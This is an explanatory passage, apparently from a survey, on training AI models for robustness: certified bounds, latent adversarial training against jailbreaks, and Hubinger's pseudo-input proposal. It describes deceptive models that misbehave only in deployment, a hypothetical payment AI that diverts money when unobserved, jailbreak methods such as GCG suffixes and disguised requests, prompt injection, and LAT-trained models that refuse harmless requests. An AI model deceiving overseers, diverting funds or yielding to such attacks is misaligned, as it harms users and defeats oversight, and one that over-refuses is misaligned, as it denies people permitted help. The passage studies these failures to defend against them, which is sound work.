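| One-step search | 0.6 |
| True maximum, and dual bound with s = 1 | 1 |
| Dual bound with the default s = u/(u − l) = ½ | 1.5 |
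| Intervals, and dual bound with s = 0 | 2 |

Since the backward pass consists of ordinary network operations, the trainer can differentiate the bound with respect to the parameters and use it as a loss. The trainer computes the ranges l and u by applying the same method to each earlier layer in turn, and this step takes the most computation.

On MNIST, with attacks allowed to change each pixel by up to a tenth of the brightness range, Kolter and Wong's network misclassified 2.9 per cent of unaltered test digits and 6.2 per cent under PGD. The bound guaranteed that no allowed attack could raise the error above 8.4 per cent, so the worst-case error is between 6.2 and 8.4 per cent. With ordinary training, the same network misclassified 1.2 per cent of unaltered digits and 94.0 per cent under PGD. Certified training took ten hours and between a hundred and a thousand times as much computation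 as ordinary training.

### Why tighter bounds have trained worse models

Training on a tighter bound has usually not worked better, although one would expect it to. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network with several relaxations. Intervals, the loosest, gave a certified accuracy of 86.8 per cent. The relaxation that Kolter and Wong use gave 69.8 per cent, and CROWN, a similar one that adapts its lower edge to each unit, gave 70.2 per cent.

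Jovanović and colleagues proved that a perfect optimiser would certify at least as many examples with a strictly tighter relaxation as with a looser one. Gradient descent is not a perfect optimiser, and two properties of the tighter bounds make them harder for it to optimise.

One problem is that the bound is discontinuous in the network's parameters. For an undecided unit, CROWN uses either zero or the unit's own input as the floor, depending on which end of the input range is further from zero. Consider a unit whose input lies between w − 1 and w + 1, where w is a parameter. While w is slightly below zero, the proven minimum of the output is 0. As soon as w rises above zero, the floor switches and the proven minimum drops to about −1. The gradient just before the jump does not reflect it, so a small update can move training into a much worse region.

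The other is sensitivity, how complicated the bound becomes as a function of the weights. When the first layer's weights move along a line, interval bounds change in straight segments. But the triangle's upper edge contains the fraction u/(u − l), and each further layer nests these fractions inside new ones. With three layers of weights and 100 units in each, the bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Such a function can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

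This explanation fits the results but does not separate the effects of the two properties. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but fixing one property tended to damage another, and no repaired version did better than intervals. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) instead smooths the loss surface, which makes the tighter bounds usable in training. This supports the view that the difficulty lies in optimisation.

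### Mixing a search with a bound

The most successful recent methods keep the interval bound but deliberately weaken it. MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average of the interval bound and the loss that PGD finds. In the tiny network, where PGD finds a loss of 0.6 and the interval bound is 2, equal weights give 1.3, which is closer to the true maximum of 1 than either number.

Another method, SABR, runs PGD first and then computes interval bounds over a small box around the point PGD finds. If the search stops at x = −0.4 and the box extends 0.2 in each direction, then x + 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and ReLU(x) is always zero. SABR therefore returns 0.8, which is less than the true maximum.

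A low mixed loss does not prove that a network is robust. After training, a separate program called a verifier tries to prove robustness. It splits the problem into cases, such as a particular undecided unit being on or off, and bounds each case separately until it finds a proof, finds a counterexample or runs out of time. Training with the mixed loss only has to produce a network that the verifier can prove robust.

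AD-CERT, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) introduced in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, changes the search half of the mixture. It first trains a teacher network with ordinary PGD. The new network then learns to match, on attacked pictures, the teacher's predictions on the unaltered ones, while the interval term keeps its robustness provable. Melis et al. tried weights between 0.0005 and 0.05 for the interval term on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. As they lowered the weight, accuracy on unaltered and attacked pictures improved throughout, but certified accuracy improved at first and then collapsed.

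### The price of proof

The table compares AD-CERT networks with their teachers, which have the same design. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Pictures and limit | Teacher: unaltered / attacked | AD-CERT: unaltered / attacked / certified |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 of the brightness range | 99.4 / 93.8 | 98.9 / 94.6 / 94.0 |
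| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | 88.7 / 72.4 | 79.2 / 68.4 / 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 73.6 / 42.0 | 53.7 / 36.7 / 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | 46.8 / 33.2 | 40.1 / 31.1 / 28.2 |

For CIFAR-10 at 8 levels, the AD-CERT network's true worst-case accuracy must lie between 35.8 and 36.7 per cent. The teacher may well be more robust, but nobody can prove it. The verifier failed on each of the first ten pictures it tried, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Training for a provable bound lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures by about 20 points.

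The gap is wider for larger uncertified networks. With early stopping, Rice and colleagues' PGD training reached 56.8 per cent accuracy under PGD at the same limit, though PGD is a weaker test than AutoAttack. The best certified accuracy in Melis and colleagues' comparison was 40.4 per cent, from SortNet, a network with a specialised design.

Progress at this limit has been slow. In the same comparison, a well-tuned version of the 2018 interval method certified 35.3 per cent, only half a point less than AD-CERT, although its accuracy on unaltered pictures was five points lower. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, gave older and newer methods the same tuning budget and also found that they performed similarly at 8 levels. On TinyImageNet, better tuning alone improved both the unaltered and certified accuracy of MTL-IBP by about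 two points, more than the margin between AD-CERT and its nearest rivals. They also point out that researchers commonly tune these methods on the test pictures. When they tuned on separate pictures for CIFAR-10, the results were consistently worse, so published certified accuracies are probably somewhat higher than the methods would achieve on new pictures.

Certificates based on a network's Lipschitz constant have scaled better. This constant limits how far the output can move per unit of change in the input. If a yes-or-no classifier has a score of 3 and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, no change shorter than 3 can reverse its answer. Multiplying the layers' constants quickly gives an upper bound for the whole network, but the bound is often loose. In the tiny network, the product is 2, although f never changes faster than x does.

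*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reduces this slack by using weight matrices that preserve distances exactly. Its largest model has two billion parameters. On ImageNet, it classified 57.0 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly and certified 41.2 per cent against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 36 brightness levels. A separately trained model of the same size certified 22.4 per cent at a length of 255 levels, compared with 14.2 per cent for an earlier model. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because the allowed sets differ. A Euclidean length of 36 allows a single pixel value to change by 36 levels, but if the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, each value changes by less than one level.

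### A price in place of a limit

All the certificates so far assume a hard limit on how far the adversary may move an input. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, let the adversary move an input any distance but charge for it. For an original example z₀, the training loss becomes

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0)=\max_{z}\big\{L(\theta, z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}$$

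where c is the cost of moving z₀ to z, usually the squared distance between them, and γ (gamma) is the price per unit of that cost. A high price keeps the adversary close to the original.

This leads to a bound for an adversary with a budget. Suppose the adversary may spend at most ρ per example on average. Its average payment is then at most γρ. By the definition of φ, its average loss minus its average payment is at most the average of φ. The worst average loss within the budget is therefore at most

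$$\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}\big[\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0)\big]$$

The inequality holds for any penalty weight, but it is useful only if the trainer can compute φ, which is itself a maximum. Sinha and colleagues can compute it under two conditions. The loss must be smooth, meaning that the rate at which its gradient changes with the input is bounded, and the penalty weight must exceed that bound. The loss minus the penalty then has a single peak, because the penalty curves upwards more sharply than the loss can, and gradient ascent finds this peak quickly. Because there is only one worst point, Danskin's theorem also gives the exact gradient for the outer update.

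ReLU networks fail the smoothness condition, so Sinha and colleagues replace the ReLUs with smooth units. If the penalty γ is too small, the search may stop at a lower peak and underestimate φ, which may make the computed bound too low. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that with small γ their method becomes a heuristic like the others. The certificate is thus available only for small perturbations. In their MNIST experiment, the single-peak condition held for 98 per cent of the training images.

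The guarantee also concerns an average. If the limit is on average squared distance, an adversary allowed to move each of 100 pictures by 0.1 can instead move one picture by 1 and leave the rest alone. To extend the guarantee from the training examples to the population they came from, the trainer must add a statistical error term. This term shrinks as the number of examples grows, but Sinha and colleagues warn that it may be too large for practical use where security is critical.

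### What a certificate covers

A certificate is a mathematical statement, and it holds only for the things it mentions.

A provable bound covers one model with one set of parameters, so further training voids it. Not every model can have such a bound. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security value of certified robustness, reports that until recently, methods that propagate bounds worked only for a narrow range of network designs.

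A certificate covers only one set of allowed changes to the input. Kolter and Wong mention specially made glasses that fooled face recognition software. A certificate for small changes to every pixel doesn't cover such glasses, and Kolter and Wong expected that realistic sets of allowed changes would rarely have the convex shape their method requires.

The bound covers one specification, which in all this work is that the model's answer stays the same, or stays correct, throughout the allowed set. A network can provably give the same answer throughout the set even if that answer is wrong, such as labelling a cat as a dog.

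The guarantee usually covers only particular examples. A certified accuracy of 65 per cent means that the verifier succeeded on 65 per cent of a fixed set of labelled pictures. For a new picture without a label, the user can still run the calculation on the network's own answer. If it proves that every picture within the limit gets the same answer, the new picture cannot be a slightly altered version of one that the network classifies differently. This check catches every such alteration, but it also flags some unaltered pictures, and passing it does not show that the network's answer is right.

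### Verification without a specification

For alignment, the specification is the hardest of these to supply. A bound can be propagated through a formula such as "the score for 'cat' stays above the score for 'dog'", but nobody has written a formula for "the assistant does nothing catastrophic".

The missing specification seemed to Christiano more like a fatal flaw than the difficulty of verifying large models did. He was more hopeful about verification because developers can train a model to be easy to verify, and may need to prove only an easy property that the model satisfies by a wide margin. The interval results give this some support, because networks did learn to make a crude bound tight, though they lost a lot of accuracy.

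One of his suggestions was to use a learned model of the overseer as the specification. This model could be very slow without causing a problem, because it would not have to run when the system is in use. But somebody would have to make sure that it was reliable.

Christiano proposed another approach, which doesn't need a formal specification. He starts from the idea that a proof is the counterpart of a search. The most direct proof that no input causes a failure would check every input one by one, which would be impossibly long. Proof methods shorten it by giving the adversary more options, as Kolter and Wong do when they allow any point in the triangle. If this stronger adversary can't cause a failure, no real one can. Christiano proposed relaxing the judge as well. Developers would take a catastrophe-checker, a person or system that can recognise a catastrophe in a real situation, and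 extend it to the relaxed situations that the stronger adversary can create. They would then train the model against that adversary, using the extended checker to decide what counts as a failure.

Relaxed situations are hard to judge because they may be impossible. In the tiny network, the interval bound describes a case where x is 1 for one unit and 0 for the other. A checker that flagged too many such cases would reject safe models, as the bound of 2 does when the threshold is 1.2, but a checker that accepted too many could miss a real failure.

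A reader also objected to Christiano that verification requires consulting the specification far more often than training does, and that consulting human judgement is expensive. Christiano answered that this need not be true if the property is easy to satisfy, for instance if any given model is close to one that has it. Even if the approach worked, he expected the result to have what he called a subtle statistical interpretation, rather than to be a certificate in the usual sense.

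## Moving the search into the model's activations

Certified training lets the adversary use activations that no real input produces, because a bound that covers too much is still valid. Latent adversarial training (LAT) also gives the adversary access to the model's internal, or "latent", activations, but searches among them instead of bounding them. This takes little enough compute to be practical for language models with billions of parameters, but it doesn't prove that the model is robust.

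### Jermyn's proposal

Researchers had been perturbing the activations of image classifiers since at least 2018, mostly as a way to make them resist small changes to pixels with little compute. In 2022 Adam Jermyn proposed latent adversarial training (LAT) for an alignment problem in which a model behaves well in training because it recognises that it is being trained, then behaves badly once in use.

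Jermyn called the model the Agent and the adversary the Surgeon. The Surgeon changes some of the Agent's activations partway through its computation, for instance by adding 5 to the output of one neuron, and the trainer updates the Agent to behave well despite these changes. The Surgeon can choose its changes by following the gradient of the loss, or by trying random changes and keeping the most damaging.

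Suppose a model misbehaves only when it sees the solution to a cryptographic problem that nobody can solve. An adversary that searches over inputs will never trigger the failure, because it would have to solve the problem. But some activation in the model must represent that the solution is valid, and the Surgeon only has to set that activation to trigger the failure.

This assumes the switch is simple enough to find. Jermyn acknowledged that a model's computation might be so scrambled, in effect encrypted, that the Surgeon could not control its behaviour. He also thought LAT could not fix a model that had already become robustly deceptive, so developers would have to use it from the start. One reader asked whether LAT might push models towards scrambled internals, since these would help them resist the Surgeon. Another replied that a model could do this only if it knew and could manipulate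 its own activations. That answers the worry about deliberate evasion, but gradient descent might favour hard-to-find switches without the model intending it.

### Untargeted and targeted attacks

The working algorithm splits the network at a chosen layer. The early part f turns the input x into activations f(x), and the later part g turns those into an output. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used the objective

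$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

This is the standard worst-case objective with δ moved from the input to the activations. A round of training goes as follows:

1. The trainer runs the input through f and records the activations.
2. The adversary uses PGD to find a change δ that raises the loss, and shrinks δ whenever its length exceeds ε.
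3. The trainer holds δ fixed and updates the parameters of both f and g to lower the loss.

This version of LAT is untargeted because the adversary only has to make the desired output less likely. If the desired output is a refusal, the adversary succeeds just as well by making the model produce gibberish as by making it produce instructions for a weapon.

Targeted LAT gives the adversary a specific bad completion ỹ to elicit. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, had the adversary find

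$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

and then trained the model to give the good completion y in spite of δ*. When they compared the two versions on jailbreaks, untargeted LAT did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

In this basic form, the adversary and the trainer no longer optimize the same quantity, so Danskin's theorem does not directly justify the update. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a version with a single objective, the loss on y minus the loss on ỹ, which the adversary raises and the trainer lowers.

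### How much freedom to give the adversary

An adversary with too much freedom can always make the model fail. Suppose a language model should never print the word "kill". If the adversary can make large changes to the activations in the last layer, it can push them straight towards that word, however safe the model is. An adversary with too little freedom finds no failures, so the model learns nothing from training against it.

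Jermyn therefore suggested keeping the Surgeon out of the last few layers, limiting the size of its changes, and letting it alter only a fraction, such as a tenth, of each layer's activations. The trainer could begin with tight limits and loosen them as the model improved. If the limits are too loose, the model keeps failing however long it trains, which is easy to notice. It is harder to notice that the limits are too tight, because they produce a low loss, as a robust model would.

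Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, saw both problems when they varied the strength of the perturbation on Qwen2.5-7B. As the strength rose from 5 to 15, the adversary became much better at eliciting harmful replies, and the trained model became much harder to jailbreak. Above 15, the adversary elicited less harmful replies, apparently because it was making the model incoherent. The trained model also became slightly easier to jailbreak and refused more harmless requests.

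The right strength also depends on the model. Chen, Wang and colleagues used a strength of 15 for Qwen2.5-7B but 1.5 for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Casper and colleagues found the size of a latent perturbation hard to interpret and hard to choose in a principled way, whereas a person can see what a limit of 8 brightness levels means for a photograph.

Researchers also choose which layers to perturb by trial and error. Casper and colleagues perturbed a single layer, the third of 24 in one language model and the fourth of 32 in another. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from perturbing several layers at once, each with its own limit, and settled on four evenly spaced layers. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, tried one layer at a time on Qwen3-8B and found that layers 8 to 16 worked best.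 Perturbing only the embeddings or the final layers was markedly less effective.

The trainer must also decide which tokens' activations the adversary may change. Sheshadri and colleagues allowed changes only at the prompt tokens, because the adversary and the trainer work with different completions. Covering too few tokens leaves the model more vulnerable. When He and colleagues applied their small trainable correction to only the last token, suffix attacks on Pythia-1.4B succeeded 61 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent when they applied it to the last twenty. The network's later layers mix information from all the tokens, so a disturbance at an unprotected token still reaches the output.

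Finally, as in continuous adversarial training, the trainer has to keep the model from refusing everything. Sheshadri and colleagues either alternated LAT with ordinary training on harmless conversations, or added a KL penalty, which grows as the model's predictions on harmless text move away from those of the original model. The penalty generally worked better. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses both to train models not to leak private information, with a loss of roughly this form:

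$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\;-\;\log\big(1-p_\theta(\tilde y\mid x,\delta^{*})\big)\;-\;\log p_\theta(y'\mid x')\;+\;\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}$$

The first term rewards the safe answer without any perturbation. The second penalises the leak under the worst perturbation found, excluding any token whose probability is already below about 0.7 per cent. The last two preserve clean performance, where x′ is an ordinary request and y′ is a good answer.

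### Neither an upper nor a lower bound

The tiny network from the discussion of interval bounds shows what a trainer can and cannot conclude from a low loss under LAT. Its loss is ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, and the true maximum is 1. Let f be the two ReLUs and g the subtraction. At x = −0.4, the activations are (0.6, 0) and the loss is 0.6. The adversary increases the loss most by raising the first activation and lowering the second by equal amounts, which adds about 1.41ε.

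| Limit ε | Activations the adversary reaches | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.67, −0.07) | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | (0.95, −0.35) | 1.31 |

With the smaller limit, LAT underestimates the worst case because the real failure, at x = 0 with activations (1, 0), is 0.4 away from the starting point. With the larger limit, LAT overestimates the worst case because it uses a state with a negative activation, which a ReLU can't produce. Casper and colleagues clip each altered activation to the range found in the current batch. This would rule out the negative value here, but not impossible combinations of individually possible values.

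In a deep network, PGD may also fail to find the highest loss within the limit. As with perturbed embeddings, the loss under LAT is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the loss under real inputs.

Casper and colleagues think LAT's potential comes from the unreachable states, even though the attackers they consider cannot edit a model's activations. They hypothesise that deeper layers represent concepts in a more abstract and compressed form, so a small change there may set off a failure that would otherwise take an unusual input to trigger. If so, training against such changes could protect the model from attacks that its developers never thought of. Only tests on real inputs can support this claim about generalisation.

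### Tests on attacks held out of training

Casper and colleagues ran such tests on images and text. They fine-tuned each model in three ways: with adversarial changes to the input, with LAT, and with random changes to the activations the same size as LAT's. The random changes served as a check on whether the adversary helps more than noise does. For each method, they plotted clean performance against robustness for many trained models and looked for the models that no other model beat on both.

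The image experiment tested a ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, against 18 kinds of attack that were not used in training. All the models with the best tradeoffs came from LAT. LAT's improvement in the area under the curve of best tradeoffs was 68 per cent greater than that of ordinary adversarial training. In most runs, ordinary adversarial training left the network more vulnerable to these attacks than before.

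The advantage was much smaller for text. One classifier had to recognise descriptions of people being injured, using data from Ziegler and colleagues. Against adversarial examples written by people, LAT's improvement was only 1.1 per cent greater than the improvement from training with perturbed embeddings. LAT did best only where clean performance and robustness were fairly balanced.

For text generation, Casper and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B-chat on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text, then on desirable text alone under each kind of perturbation. On one dataset, LAT suppressed the undesirable text with less damage to the desirable text than perturbing the embeddings did. On the other dataset, the two kinds of text were so similar that no method could suppress one without the other. LAT's results on removing planted triggers were mixed.

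These comparisons may slightly favor LAT, because Casper and colleagues chose which layer to perturb by looking for high clean and robust performance, and ordinary adversarial training has no equivalent setting. They also found LAT less predictable and harder to configure.

### Jailbreaks, clean performance and compute

Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT against jailbreaks. They generated harmful requests, each with a harmful reply and a refusal. Plain refusal training made the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely. They added perturbations of the embeddings and of layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 to this training. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B, in per cent except for the last row.

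| Test | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding attacks and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Language-model attacker (PAIR) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Suffix plus many examples of compliance | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| General knowledge exam (MMLU) | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
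| Harmless requests answered | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Training compute, relative | – | 1 | 9 |

The Llama-3 results do not show how much the deeper perturbations contributed, because the model was also trained on perturbed embeddings. Sheshadri and colleagues tested the embedding attacks alone on Llama-2-7B, where adding LAT gave the best average robustness for the same ninefold compute.

On Llama-2-7B, LAT matched or outperformed R2D2, which trains on suffixes found by GCG, on all but one of the measures of robustness and clean performance. R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many passes through the network as plain refusal training and over 700 times as many as LAT, but it used only about 36 times as many GPU hours as LAT.

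R2D2 takes much less compute when it reuses old suffixes. He and colleagues used this approach in their classifier tests, where suffix attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 58 per cent of the time after R2D2 and 2 per cent after LAT, though more training might have helped R2D2. They estimate that even in LAT, the search takes about two thirds of the computation when it uses eight steps of PGD.

The attack success rates in the table may be too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that in some cases most of the successes their automated judge reported were false alarms. But they could still get the trained model to give instructions for a petrol bomb by presenting the request as a question from a history lesson.

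Later tests suggest that LAT damages clean performance more than these results imply. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) found that a LAT-trained Llama-3-8B lost less than two points on MMLU, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 75.4 to 45.8 per cent. Evidently, a multiple-choice exam like MMLU can fail to detect a lot of damage. The paper also reports that Llama-2-7B's score on harmless requests fell from 78 to 13 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the 96.2 per cent compliance that Sheshadri and colleagues measured, although the two papers used different test requests.

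### Covering more kinds of failure

Targeted LAT trains against the particular bad completions in its dataset, most of which simply comply with the request. Real jailbreaks also elicit harmful text as role-play, as computer code or in other languages. Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore removed the target completion and had the adversary search for many different changes in behaviour at once.

Their adversary searches for 64 directions in the activations of layer 10. For each direction, it measures the average change that a push in that direction causes at layer 20 over a batch of harmful requests. It collects these changes as the columns of a matrix C and maximises the nuclear norm of C, which is the sum of its singular values. This rewards changes that are large and that differ from each other. Two columns of length 1 give a nuclear norm of about 1.41 if they are identical, but 2 if they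 are at right angles. The trainer then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests under each of these pushes.

This objective does not measure harm, so the adversary could in principle find large but harmless changes. In one trace of the search, however, the share of harmful replies rose from 17 per cent to 72 per cent after two steps.

The next table compares the original model, targeted LAT and the target-free method, in that order. The first two results columns give the average harmfulness of the replies on a scale from 0 to 100. CodeChameleon is an attack that disguises a request as a programming task. The last column gives the percentage of harmless but sensitive-looking requests that the model refused.

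| Model | Mean of seven attacks | CodeChameleon | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 / 10.2 / 4.1 | 23.3 / 19.9 / 6.3 | 5.6 / 21.5 / 12.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.7 / 6.6 / 4.2 | 22.3 / 19.2 / 8.3 | 10.0 / 38.4 / 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.8 / 12.7 / 5.3 | 25.9 / 22.8 / 8.9 | 1.2 / 4.7 / 4.2 |

Targeted LAT hardly helped against CodeChameleon, which supports the diagnosis that the method's training covered too narrow a range. The target-free method helped a great deal, but its refusal figures may be better than they would be on other test sets, because its training data included other requests from the same collection as the test requests.

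The evidence that variety causes the improvement is weaker. On Qwen2.5-7B, training on the 64 most dissimilar of 512 directions worked as well as training on all 512, and both did better than training on a single targeted direction. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than number, but they did not report a run with 64 similar directions, which would be needed to separate the two. They also acknowledge that adding a vector to the activations explores only states close to a normal one, and that real jailbreaks probably spread over a more complicated region.

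Another way to widen the range is to put some real text back into training. Zhang and colleagues describe MixAT, a 2025 method that combines perturbed embeddings with some token-level attacks and takes about as long as training on perturbed embeddings alone.

Sometimes the continuous search brings no benefit. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent reads. They gave the adversary ten adjustable embeddings to insert into the injected text and tried six set-ups on Llama-3.1-8B. After this training, injections succeeded 2.2 to 7.0 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent after training on fixed text attacks. In the worst case, the score on a hard general knowledge exam fell from 46.7 to 25.9 per cent. The test was weak because training on fixed attacks had already almost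 solved it, and an attack that adapted to the model might have shown clearer differences between the methods. Chen, Peng and colleagues used attacks in real text for the rest of their work.

### Training on personality statements

Le and colleagues used training data even less related to the failures that the training is supposed to prevent. Their dataset consists of 66 short statements like those in personality questionnaires, with no harmful requests. The model learns to agree with statements such as "I love to help others" and to disagree with undesirable ones, while the adversary perturbs its activations to make it answer the other way. The researchers hope that the activations behind these answers overlap with those that make a model avoid harm.

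On Llama-3-8B, this worked about as well as LAT on harmful requests, with far less damage. GCG's success rate fell from 27 per cent to zero, while the arithmetic score fell only from 75.4 to 73.7 per cent. On Llama-2-7B, the version tuned to preserve clean performance lowered GCG's success rate only from 40 to 34 per cent.

Merzouk and colleagues refined the method by using only undesirable statements, such as "I insult people". On Qwen3-8B, the success rate of direct harmful requests fell almost to zero within 30 training steps. Targeted LAT took 100 steps to reach about 5 per cent, and used 4,947 harmful requests and 165,297 harmless ones. On Mistral-7B, which started out much less safe, eight steps cut GCG's success rate from 78 to 3 per cent, but direct requests still succeeded 33 per cent of the time.

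A model trained to reject statements might have learned to reject everything. To check this, Merzouk and colleagues tested models on 1,000 harmless prompts that look toxic. The original Qwen3-8B refused 53 per cent of them, the personality-trained model 66 per cent and the LAT-trained model 99 per cent, so general reluctance does not seem to explain the whole effect of personality training on Qwen3-8B. General reluctance is harder to rule out for the earlier version, because Le and colleagues found that it refused 97.3 per cent of the same prompts, almost as many as the LAT-trained model's 99.6 per cent.

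The content of the statements may also matter less for safety than the method's name suggests. Merzouk and colleagues repeated the training with reversed answers, with randomly shuffled answers, and with statements about traits unrelated to safety, such as an interest in art. Each version could eventually make direct harmful requests fail, but only with severe damage to the model's general knowledge. But Le and colleagues found that reversing the answers made Llama-3-8B more vulnerable to most attacks. One reading is that enough latent adversarial training on almost any short reply can stop a model from complying, and that well-chosen statements mainly allow this to happen before the model loses its other abilities. Merzouk and colleagues suggest comparing the direction in activation space that their training strengthens with the direction behind ordinary refusals, which would help test this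 reading.

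## Asking for a description of a failure instead of an example

When nobody can produce an input, latent adversarial training sets the activations that the input would cause. Christiano suggested another approach, which Hubinger developed in 2019 in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. The adversary describes a situation in which the model would behave unacceptably, and an overseer judges whether the model really would, without either of them having to construct the situation.

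### Pseudo-inputs

Suppose a company lets an AI system make its payments. The system behaves well unless it sees convincing evidence that nobody can read its logs, and then it diverts money. To trigger this with a real input, an adversary would have to forge the evidence well enough to fool the system, perhaps with weeks of consistent emails and server messages. It is much easier to write a description, called a pseudo-input, such as "an input that contains convincing evidence that nobody can read the logs". Hubinger had in mind future situations that nobody can predict in full detail, and inputs that contain the answer to a puzzle nobody can yet solve.

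Formally, a pseudo-input α is a test that every possible input x either passes or fails, so it picks out a set of inputs without listing any of them. An ordinary adversarial example is the special case in which exactly one input passes. Allowing descriptions therefore gives the adversary more to choose from, as does allowing changes to the activations.

Christiano set two conditions on the pseudo-inputs that the adversary may use. The model must still be able to avoid behaving unacceptably on all of them without too much difficulty. If the model does behave unacceptably on any of them, the adversary must be able to find one easily.

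He would allow a description such as "an input that contains X", but not a description of whatever inputs would turn the model murderous towards all of humanity, because that already assumes the failure. Even a perfectly safe model could not pass such a test, and no amount of training would lower the penalty. But if the trainer allows only descriptions that somebody can turn into a real input, the adversary has to search for real inputs again and will miss the same failures. The trainer faces much the same choice in latent adversarial training when deciding how large a perturbation to allow.

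### An overseer built from the model

Hubinger proposes that an overseer write the descriptions and judge them. This overseer is built from the model M by a procedure called amplification. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines the amplified model, written Amp(M), as a human who answers a question with access to M.

For example, a person might want to know when the payment system would divert money. They could ask it which kinds of evidence affect its decisions, have it summarise thousands of past payments, look at its activations during some of them, and compare the results. Each query may be simple, but the person can make many and combine the answers. The hope is that Amp(M) can find out anything M knows, and also work out things M could not in one go.

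Amplification is also supposed to keep the overseer smarter than the model as the model improves. In the simplest version, the trainer teaches M to imitate Amp(M). The improved M makes the person consulting it more capable, and the trainer repeats the process. M can answer some questions in the person's place, either a fixed fraction of the time or whenever it is confident.

This assumes that people can break a hard task into easier questions. Hubinger acknowledged that if some tasks depend on insight that no series of smaller questions can replace, amplification would not produce a system that can do them. The same limit would presumably apply to the overseer, since spotting a subtle failure may also take insight.

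### The yes-or-no penalty

The first version of the penalty uses two questions. The trainer asks Amp(M) for a pseudo-input on which M is especially likely to recommend something unacceptable, and calls the answer Adv(M). The trainer then asks Amp(M) whether M is unacceptable on that pseudo-input. The checker C returns 1 for yes and 0 for no, so the penalty is

$$L_M = C\big(M,\,\mathrm{Adv}(M)\big)$$

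The payment system gets a penalty of 1 if the overseer can name the missing logs as a danger and sees that the system would divert money. The outer update changes M, and the trainer asks both questions again. A penalty of 0 means the overseer judged M acceptable on the worst description it could think of.

Hubinger saw two weaknesses in this version. It depends entirely on a rule that excludes descriptions like the one about killing everyone, and such a rule may be awkward to write. It also gives the same weight to a situation that will arise every day and one that will almost certainly never arise.

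A model might also fail on a tenth of the inputs that fit a description, so a yes-or-no checker needs a threshold for how many failures are too many. And a penalty that can only be 0 or 1 usually stays the same after a small change to the parameters, so it doesn't show the trainer whether the model is getting closer to acceptable.

### The probabilistic penalty

Hubinger's second version replaces the yes-or-no verdict with two probabilities:

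$$L_M = P_M\big(\alpha(x)\big)\;\times\;P_M\big(C(M,x)\,\big|\,\alpha(x)\big),\qquad \alpha=\mathrm{Adv}(M)$$

Here x is an input that M will receive in deployment (real use after training). The first factor is the probability that x fits the adversary's description. The second is the probability that M behaves unacceptably on x, given that x fits. The subscript in P_M indicates that Amp(M) estimates both probabilities.

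Suppose one input in a thousand contains convincing evidence that nobody can read the logs, and the payment system diverts money in 90 per cent of those cases. The penalty is then 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 per input. At 10,000 inputs a day, the system would divert about nine payments daily.

The trainer no longer has to be so careful about which descriptions to allow, because an outlandish one makes the first factor tiny and so adds almost nothing to the penalty. If some failures are much worse than others, the trainer can replace the probability of failure with the expected harm.

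Having an overseer estimate a probability also helps when nobody knows whether any input fits the description. Hubinger's example was a model that misbehaves when its input contains a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. In 2019 an adversary could not have shown that such an input was possible. A yes-or-no check that required proof that the input could exist would have missed the danger, but an overseer could have assigned it a modest probability.

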